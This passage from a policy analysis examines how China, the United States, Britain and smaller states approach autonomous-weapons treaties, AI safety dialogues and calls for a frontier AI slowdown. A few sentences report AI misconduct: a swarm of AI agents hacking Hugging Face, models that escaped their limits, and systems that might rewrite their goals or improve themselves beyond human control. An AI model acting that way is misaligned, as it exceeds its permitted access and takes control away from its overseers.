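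India's concern that a treaty could widen the technology gap between countries fits the prediction that a state hoping to catch up will refuse a freeze. Pakistan and India are both far behind in frontier AI, but they disagree about a treaty because they are in different positions relative to each other.

China has been the hardest to classify. In 2018 it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. It defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover only those that nobody could stop after launch and that could learn new abilities on their own. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and inspectors could not verify, before a war began, that a country would obey a ban on using it. China would so give up very little, as it did when it pledged not to use nuclear weapons first.

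China has since said that a treaty is the right way to regulate autonomous weapons, once states agree on a definition, but it has abstained in all four years of voting. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A close follower benefits from ambiguity because it can continue its research, avoid the criticism that the United States and Russia attract, and decide later whether a ban would help it.

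### Negotiations under the weapons convention

Negotiating a treaty requires more of a government than voting for a resolution. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September 2026 all 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A day earlier, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the parties could agree because of American and Russian opposition. Campaigners criticised leading countries for delaying the work, but the agreement shows that opponents of a treaty may still accept a shared definition.

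A conference in November then had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it do so. All seven are far behind the leaders in AI, and none is among the fifteen largest military spenders. They would give up less under such rules than the major military powers would, though a treaty might affect the arms industries of Belgium and Brazil.

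Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing The Guardian, describes a plan from 50 states led by Ireland. Experts would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and presented a draft that year. The United States instead proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

Russia delayed the conference on its first day by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union. At the end, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had supported regulation, according to *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026).

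The United States and Russia both resisted binding rules, but diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith and thought the Americans were looking for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting. By their account, the leading state in AI was easier to bargain with than one far behind it.

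The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Bot Mutiny lists both among the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but Antena 3 lists them among the military powers that opposed a binding law in November. They may have changed their position, or they may have been willing to negotiate without promising a binding result. If the earlier table counted both as opponents, 10 of the 13 large military spenders among the distant followers would be against a treaty, up from 8.

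China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, according to Antena 3. Because Russia was certain to object, neither had to show whether it would sign. Consensus rules let a government appear more cooperative than it is if another government is willing to take the blame for blocking an agreement.

### What diplomats say about their positions

Public votes do not show how a government weighed its options. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed diplomats about this for SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The interviewees included representatives of states in all five UN regional groups and people from outside government. Blanchard and Goussac promised them confidentiality and supplemented the interviews with official documents and statements.

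They identify several kinds of consideration that shape national positions:

- what an agreement would require, and how much effect it would have
- whether this is the right time to act, and whether to proceed in small steps or all at once
- the international and domestic political situation
- whether the negotiations are legitimate, and which states would join the result
- whether new rules would fit with other talks and agreements

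Capability could influence several of these. A government with advanced weapons would care more about what a treaty banned, and one with a dangerous neighbour would care more about whether that neighbour joined. But others are unrelated to military strength, such as the choice of forum. Some governments, most of them Western, think that talks on autonomous weapons belong only in the CCW.

Blanchard and Goussac found that diplomats seldom mention these considerations in public debate, so the only choice appears to be for or against a treaty. A table that sorts states into supporters and opponents has the same weakness, because two governments in the "opposed" column might disagree about a voluntary code or a ban on one type of weapon.

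The interviews also help explain the large majorities in the General Assembly. States that want a treaty have kept the discussions in New York modest so that Western governments committed to the CCW continue to support them. The 2024 resolution won 166 votes partly because it was carefully drafted, and a stronger one would probably have won fewer.

Diplomats can reveal motives in confidential interviews that they leave out of official speeches, but they may still cite legal or procedural concerns instead of military advantage. Because the interviews are anonymous, readers also cannot check whether diplomats from weaker states gave different reasons than diplomats from stronger ones.

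### Voluntary declarations

Governments that oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons can still support voluntary principles. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for armed forces to test their AI systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states endorsed it, including Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea, which all oppose such a treaty. China, India and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

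The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, the second in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| Text | States endorsing it | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
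| US political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Not invited |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | No |

Supporters of the Seoul text affirmed that military AI must comply with international law, but promised only to keep discussing how to ensure this. Blanchard and Goussac consider the results of these meetings too general to change how states behave. They make an exception for the American initiative, which focuses on helping like-minded countries develop the necessary skills.

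The United States led its own declaration in 2023 but refused to endorse a similar text in 2026, while remaining ahead in AI. China endorsed the first summit's text but neither of the next two, while remaining a close follower. Capability does not explain either change. The American refusal fits the Trump administration's broader opposition to international rules for AI, and the US military's rapid adoption of AI reinforces that opposition.

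The lists are also an unreliable measure of willingness to cooperate because the organisers chose whom to invite. Russia, for example, had no opportunity to accept or reject the text in The Hague or Seoul. Signing also may not show much restraint. Armed forces already want weapons that work as intended, so a promise to test them may require little they would not do anyway.

### What the votes reveal about a slowdown

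Voting for rules, like proposing them, requires almost no sacrifice from a state that has no autonomous weapons and no plans to acquire them. A vote against a popular resolution is better evidence of a government's preferences, because the government accepts criticism to keep its freedom of action. Abstention is harder to interpret, as the different cases of Ukraine and China show.

For the same reason, a large majority in the General Assembly for slowing frontier AI would be weak evidence. Whether development slowed would depend on the few countries that host leading developers or the data centres they need.

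A limit on autonomous weapons would also leave most frontier AI development unrestricted. The United States could stop using weapons that choose their own targets while its companies kept training more capable general-purpose models. China could likewise ban the use of such weapons and still try to catch up in every other kind of AI, so its openness to a weapons treaty is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on frontier AI.

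Russia's record in Geneva also does not show that it would oppose a slowdown, since it would give up much less under a slowdown than under rules on autonomous weapons. It might even welcome a limit on American companies, as long as inspectors stayed away from its own military sites.

The votes provide no evidence about whether governments that vote for rules every year would obey them if that meant giving up a weapon they wanted, because no binding rule specifically on autonomous weapons exists. The negotiations in Geneva may not produce one by 2028.

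## China's record as a close follower, and the American response

China's votes on autonomous weapons are weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit on frontier AI, and its wider diplomacy is more informative. Since 2023 the Chinese government has proposed several safety initiatives and accepted others from the United States, but it has not publicly proposed a slowdown or agreed to one. The American government has also refused to slow down, although the United States leads the race. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 came mostly from American companies and their employees.

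### Proposals to other countries

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Its principles are that governments should test AI systems according to their level of risk, keep them under human control, and discuss creating an international institution under the UN. It also calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and for none to use a technological monopoly to disrupt another's supplies.

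The last principle is the only one that would require a major concession from the United States. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules the day before Xi's announcement. Xi was therefore asking for safety measures that would not slow Chinese developers, and for the United States to give up one of its main ways of staying ahead.

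In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and it passed without a vote and with American support. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March. Both resolutions covered only civilian AI and required no government to give anything up, so each rival could easily support the other's.

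A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its plan to win the AI race, and Li's proposal gave other governments an alternative to it.

All three proposals fit the prediction that trailing states want access more than limits. They count as safety initiatives, although the resolution on capacity-building is more about development than risk. They are weak evidence that China would restrain itself, because none of them required it to.

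### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

China's talks with the United States have dealt with narrower risks. In May 2024 officials from the two countries met in Geneva to discuss AI. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

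The most specific promise came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China, the close follower, was accepting a proposal from the United States, the leading state. In May 2024 an American official had publicly invited China and Russia to match the promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

The Lima statement is close to a reciprocal commitment, although neither president made his promise formally conditional on the other's. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not limit AI development more broadly. China probably gave up little by agreeing, since a government that insists on the Communist Party's control of the armed forces has no obvious wish to let software launch its missiles. Inspectors could not easily verify compliance, because nuclear command systems are among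 any state's most closely guarded secrets.

China's acceptance is still informative. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, it was willing to make a promise about AI and nuclear weapons, even though the dispute over Taiwan had not ended.

### The 2026 dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Bessent announced that the dialogue existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four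 days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two men had held a first dialogue on AI as part of the two countries' trade consultations, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported.

The presidents endorsed both measures at their Washington summit later that week. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China's government called the technology AI and promised one "in November 2026". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

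The channel is meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, American officials would need a quick and credible way to explain that nobody had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could now reassure the other.

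A notification system also requires relatively little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two countries need only recognise that they share a vulnerability. Bucknall and colleagues likewise judged common procedures to be among the safer forms of cooperation.

Governments have not always used such channels well. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An AI channel is also difficult because most frontier systems belong to companies, and a government can report an incident only if it learns of it in time. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher, considers the lack of company involvement a serious omission.

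The United States leads in AI and proposed the channel, which is evidence against the idea that trailing states are the main source of safety initiatives. China could learn something about the most advanced American systems from an honest accident report, but the risk is small because each government would decide what to disclose. The American lead may even have made the offer easier. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

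### Whether the dialogue met in November

The timing of the new dialogue remained vague through the autumn. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be held, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible departments, according to Wallstreetcn. In a November speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

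Trump and Xi discussed AI, among other subjects, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Two days later the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a session of the dialogue for 27 November.

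No public report shows that this session took place. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the session, but neither government is known to have published a result.

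In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research says that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks. American officials were quarrelling over how to restrict chips, and she thinks the Chinese did not know whom they could talk to. If she is right, a delay in the talks would show little about China's interest in AI safety.

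The main result of November was an understanding about military AI, known from the American side. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

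China's foreign ministry gave a more general public account, which mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. It is also unclear whether the understanding requires a commander to approve each attack or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

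The table sorts the measures by kind and proposer.

| Measure | Proposer | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | China | Safety initiative | Principles without obligations |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, 2024 | China | Safety initiative, mainly about access | Adopted with American support |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | United States | Close to a reciprocal commitment | China accepted |
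| World AI cooperation organisation, 2025 | China | Safety initiative | Would add a forum, not a limit |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Unclear; both announced it | Safety initiative | First talks in September, no confirmed session in November |
| Incident channel, 2026 | United States | Safety initiative | China accepted in principle |
| Human involvement in major military operations, 2026 | Unclear; Bessent announced it | Close to a reciprocal commitment | No written text, no monitoring |

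China proposed global measures, while the United States proposed the nuclear promise and the incident channel directly to China. Neither government proposed a slowdown.

### Calls for a slowdown in the United States

The best-known proposal for a slowdown came from a company in the leading state. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI until people understood its risks better. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Employees in the American AI industry also backed slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

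According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Amodei wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips, but he also wrote that pacing AI development globally would require Chinese cooperation. A slowdown on those terms would probably preserve the American lead, so it resembles the advantage-seeking arms control that Maurer describes.

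Self-interest is not a complete explanation, because the companies also compete with each other. Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November, and both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman said the slowdown had created a real competitive disadvantage. Accepting that disadvantage makes their concern more credible, although outsiders would need to know more about the companies' work to judge how much they gave up. Amodei's new proposals included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

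Trump's government refused to slow AI development. According to an Axios report relayed by the Chinese site Sina, the administration in mid-September was explicitly rejecting the industry's calls for a slowdown while Bessent prepared to discuss shared risks with China. Trump argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States. At the Washington summit he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

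Trump's position was not entirely consistent. He told Fox News during the same trip that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation and would work on it together. Bessent also separated safety from competition, saying that the military understanding would not affect the race and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The United States shows why a country's policy cannot be predicted from its position in the race alone. Amodei and Trump both argued from the American lead, but Amodei thought it left room to slow down and Trump thought it was a reason to keep going. Access to information may explain part of the difference. Developers see their newest systems and how they fail before anyone else, so they may become alarmed first. But Zuckerberg and other executives with similar access were less willing to slow down, so commercial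 interests and personal judgement matter too.

American policy could also change without any change in the capability gap. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. One Democratic member, Yassamin Ansari, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her view does not represent her party's, but it shows that the refusal is a particular government's policy rather than an inherent result of being the leading state.

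### Whether China had already refused

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that China had already rejected a slowdown. If he was right, an American pause would have been pointless unless the United States could safely pause alone. China's statements support a weaker claim than his.

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times accused him of following a Cold War playbook and filling his proposal with measures to contain China. Neither response addresses whether China would slow down if the United States did the same and lifted its chip restrictions.

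Later comments by Chinese experts came closer to a refusal. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to determine the pace. Both men have official connections, but they spoke weeks after the Washington summit and were not announcing government policy.

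Sacks was probably right that China would have rejected Amodei's terms. Beijing would probably also resist a freeze on better terms, since it has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. But no government had publicly offered China a reciprocal slowdown, so Sacks was treating a likely refusal as an actual one. His claim also obscured his own side's refusal. Each government could cite the other's reluctance as a reason to continue, without having to find out whether the other would accept a serious offer.

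### Whether a lag makes the danger seem distant

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, suggests that trailing can make a country less interested in a slowdown by making the danger seem less urgent. The leading American companies are trying to use AI to build better AI, and many of their leaders think this process could soon become too fast for people to control. Chinese companies are trying this too, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe the dangerous stage is a long way off.

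In Chan's account, Chinese policymakers seem to share this view. They focus on securing supplies and spreading AI through the economy, and they see little reason to slow down for a crisis they do not expect soon. Chinese companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap. This would lower China's willingness to accept a slowdown even if it did not fear American domination.

The argument depends more on the gap in chips than on the gap in models. If China were seven months behind in models, and self-improvement were about to take off in America, a Chinese takeoff would follow within months. The danger would be distant for China only if takeoff required far more computing power than Chinese companies could obtain. That is possible, given China's chip shortage, but nobody knows how much computing power takeoff would need.

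Chan also reports evidence to the contrary. Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in July 2026. A senior official at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited incidents in which American models had escaped their limits. Chinese officials also became more worried about cyberattacks after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. TC260 had warned in its framework that AI was already starting to improve itself.

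Scientists at the Hong Kong forum were also concerned about AI risks. Xue Lan, who runs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He cautioned that a developer may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gao wanted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted companies to report incidents.

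These statements weaken the claim that Chinese experts reject a slowdown because they think the danger is remote. Several take the danger seriously and still prefer to regulate particular systems. Gong, for example, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. On this view, a slowdown is the wrong remedy even if the danger is near.

Chan's argument may still be right about most companies and officials. A few prominent speakers are a small sample, and people invited to a conference on AI governance are likely to be more concerned than others. Officials can also warn about American models to make a political point. The incidents they cite happened in American laboratories, so officials who believe that AI is dangerous can conclude that the United States needs to change its conduct first.

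### Other explanations of China's conduct

China's record fits its position as a close follower fairly well. China avoids limits on development, asks for access and accepts safety measures that do not slow it down. But its leaders kept asking for human control of AI, equal rights to development and a leading role for the UN even as the gap with the United States narrowed between the spring of 2024 and the end of 2025. Either the gap changed too little to affect their policy, or something else was driving that policy.

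American export controls are a strong rival explanation. Chinese officials complained about restrictions in the 2023 initiative and at Geneva, and the 2026 dialogue is part of the trade consultations, which also cover chips and tariffs. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the spiral of new controls and has an incentive to preserve its relationship with Trump. Talking about AI safety may help preserve that relationship without requiring China to give up much.

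However, China did not withdraw its calls for cooperation when the controls became stricter. On 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, where Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. A wish for American chips therefore cannot fully explain China's calls for cooperation, although China might order more if it could buy better ones.

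The controls are also hard to separate from China's position in the race. The United States can impose them because it leads in chips, and they help keep China behind. A government would behave in much the same way whether it objected to the controls or to being second.

Concern for domestic stability explains China's rules at home better than its proposals abroad. Chan lists the political risks that worry Chinese officials, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that give forbidden answers about Taiwan or the Tiananmen protests, and chatbots that could help a mass movement form. These fears give the government a reason to control what AI tells the public. They do not require it to slow research, and a government that relies on economic growth for support has a reason to avoid doing so.

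A bid for leadership among developing countries better explains what China proposes and where. China announced its first initiative to Belt and Road partners, made capacity-building the subject of its UN resolution, and offered to host a new organisation. Many developing countries want affordable technology more than limits on frontier models, which they do not build. China could seek their support whether it was ahead of the United States or behind it.

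The competition for partners continued in November 2026. The United States and nine other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Australia, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and infrastructure, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported. Within a week, Australia also agreed to set up an AI dialogue with China on safety, governance and applications, according to United Daily News. As a distant follower, Australia could cooperate with both rivals without choosing between their proposals.

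The desire for leadership explains less well why China accepted the nuclear statement and the incident channel, since neither directly gave developing countries anything. Fear of accidents or of war with the United States is a simpler explanation for both, and a leading state could have the same fear. Relative position best explains why China's proposals do not limit how fast its own developers may advance.

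### What one country's record cannot prove

China is the only close follower in frontier AI, so its behaviour cannot show how close followers behave in general. It is also a nuclear power, a one-party state, a very large economy and the target of American export controls, and nobody can tell from a single case which of these traits affect its willingness to cooperate. A democracy seven months behind, allied to the United States and free to buy American chips, might accept limits that China would refuse.

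The record also contains no direct test of China's willingness to accept a slowdown. Such a test would need an American offer with a date, a limit binding on both countries, and a method of verification. China's response to Amodei's essay is a poor substitute, because a company cannot bind the American government or lift its export controls. Diplomats may have discussed a slowdown in private, in which case the public record would be misleading about both governments.

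There is even less evidence about compliance. The nuclear statement and the military understanding have no published inspection arrangements, and the incident channel has no public history of use. A prompt report from Chinese officials after a serious incident in China would be better evidence than another speech about human control. Silence would be harder to interpret, since the company involved might not have told the government.

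If China took the lead in frontier AI, its behavior would provide a better test of whether trailing explains its current policy. If it kept asking for UN-led rules and shared technology, trailing probably mattered less than its wish for international leadership. If it began to restrict access and resist common rules, its earlier requests would look more like a result of being behind.

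## Safety initiatives by states far behind the frontier

States far behind the frontier have hosted all the main AI summits since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 many such states called for new controls on frontier AI. They asked for testing, incident reports, common standards and access to the technology, but none of their main proposals would limit how fast anyone develops frontier AI.

### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

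The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more summits followed.

| Summit | Conveners | Main text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Ministers' statement on severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
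| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or through misuse. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits.

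The Seoul summit came closest to a slowdown. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set a limit on the risk they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that limit. This was a conditional pause, but each company set its own limit and no government could penalise it for breaking the promise.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also said in Seoul that they would develop proposals for shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. Britain and France had both made this promise, so even an easy commitment by states far behind the frontier can lapse within a year.

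President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries signed the summit's statement, while US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. A year later India, the first developing country to host the summit, focused on access to computing power, data and skills. The New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary steps, which helps to explain why the United States signed it even though its delegation rejected global governance.

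Every host was far behind the frontier, so distance from it cannot explain why the summits moved from safety to investment and access. The hosts' own interests explain it better. Britain wanted a role in testing models, France had Mistral AI and was looking for investors, and India wanted affordable AI for a very large population. The change of American president between the Seoul and Paris summits also made a strong safety text harder to agree on.

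### Britain's changes of course

Britain created the first state AI safety institute in November 2023, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. In February 2025, under Labour, Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, and three days later it renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had no frontier developer of its own on either date.

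The government said it refused the Paris text because it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. This explanation has some merit, since the statement contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley declaration. A government that cared about frontier risks could reasonably have found it too weak.

But the text was weak, and Britain had almost nothing to lose by signing it, as dozens of other countries did. Many critics suspected that Britain refused in order to stay close to the new Trump administration, but officials denied this. Britain had much to gain from that relationship. In September 2025 American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in the country. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security but added that this should not be seen as weakening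 Britain's relationship with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The change of party in July 2024 is a weaker explanation. Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, so its stated policy was stricter than the Conservatives'. In office it gave more weight to economic growth, and it had introduced no such law by the time of the Paris summit.

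In 2026 Britain became more ambitious again. Its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wants other governments to accept:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can intervene
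- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and Burnham wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November of that year. None of his guardrails limits the speed of AI development. However, he also wants human control "at every level" of that development, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If governments enforced this strictly, companies could not let AI systems build their successors unsupervised, which might slow development. It is unclear whether Burnham intends that.

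He said he was acting now because of warnings from the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and because of a recent cyberattack on the British welfare department that he said AI tools had made possible. Both reasons concern danger, not Britain's place in the race. The institute had kept studying loss of control after it was renamed, so the renaming changed British policy less than it seemed to at the time.

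Britain's lack of computing power helps explain the form of its policy. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the country cannot compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, and has instead tried to put itself at the centre of the debate on oversight. The institute gives Britain something that the leading companies and other governments want, and in return its experts get early access to some of the most advanced models. A slowdown proposal would bring no comparable benefit and could strain the relationships that access depends on.

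### The network of safety institutes

The Seoul summit also led to an international network of AI safety institutes. The United States chaired its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. The members compared methods and jointly tested some models, including AI agents, to learn whether results held across languages and laboratories.

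The United States then dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The United States, the leading state in AI, had been the network's first chair, but the network now depended more on Britain, which was far behind the frontier.

According to the Associated Press, the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Burnham's government has also offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing test methods and knowledge of advanced systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement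 of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

A trailing state that funds an AI safety institute makes a real contribution, but these institutes cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. The British institute sees unreleased models because developers let it, so a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw access.

### The calls of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland published a joint appeal with leaders of 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and suggests that UN members explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states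 "when capability thresholds are crossed".

That last idea could lead to a slowdown, since states that met after a model crossed a threshold might decide to halt its development. The signatories did not say that states should do so. They wrote nine days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier and had an obvious opportunity to endorse a slowdown, but they only welcomed recent initiatives to manage the risks.

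The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but not Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India or Brazil. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain's absence as noticeable, although Burnham used his UN speech to promise British leadership on a global agreement. He may have preferred to lead his own initiative. *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, reports that leaders from 31 countries later attended an online meeting on the Nordic appeal and that experts were to study possible international mechanisms.

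Macron launched a separate Paris Call on 9 November. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers who joined the call agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but insisted that states could supervise models in different ways.

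Barbados, which is very far behind the frontier, then hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks and said the aim was "not to stop innovation", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

EU ministers discussed a global AI safety agreement on 1 December. Hungary wanted the EU to initiate one and had proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico, reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Europe needed to catch up in advanced models. His government had signed the Nordic appeal ten weeks earlier. Trying to catch up is compatible with an agreement that covers testing and incidents, but would conflict with one that froze development.

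### What leverage middle powers have

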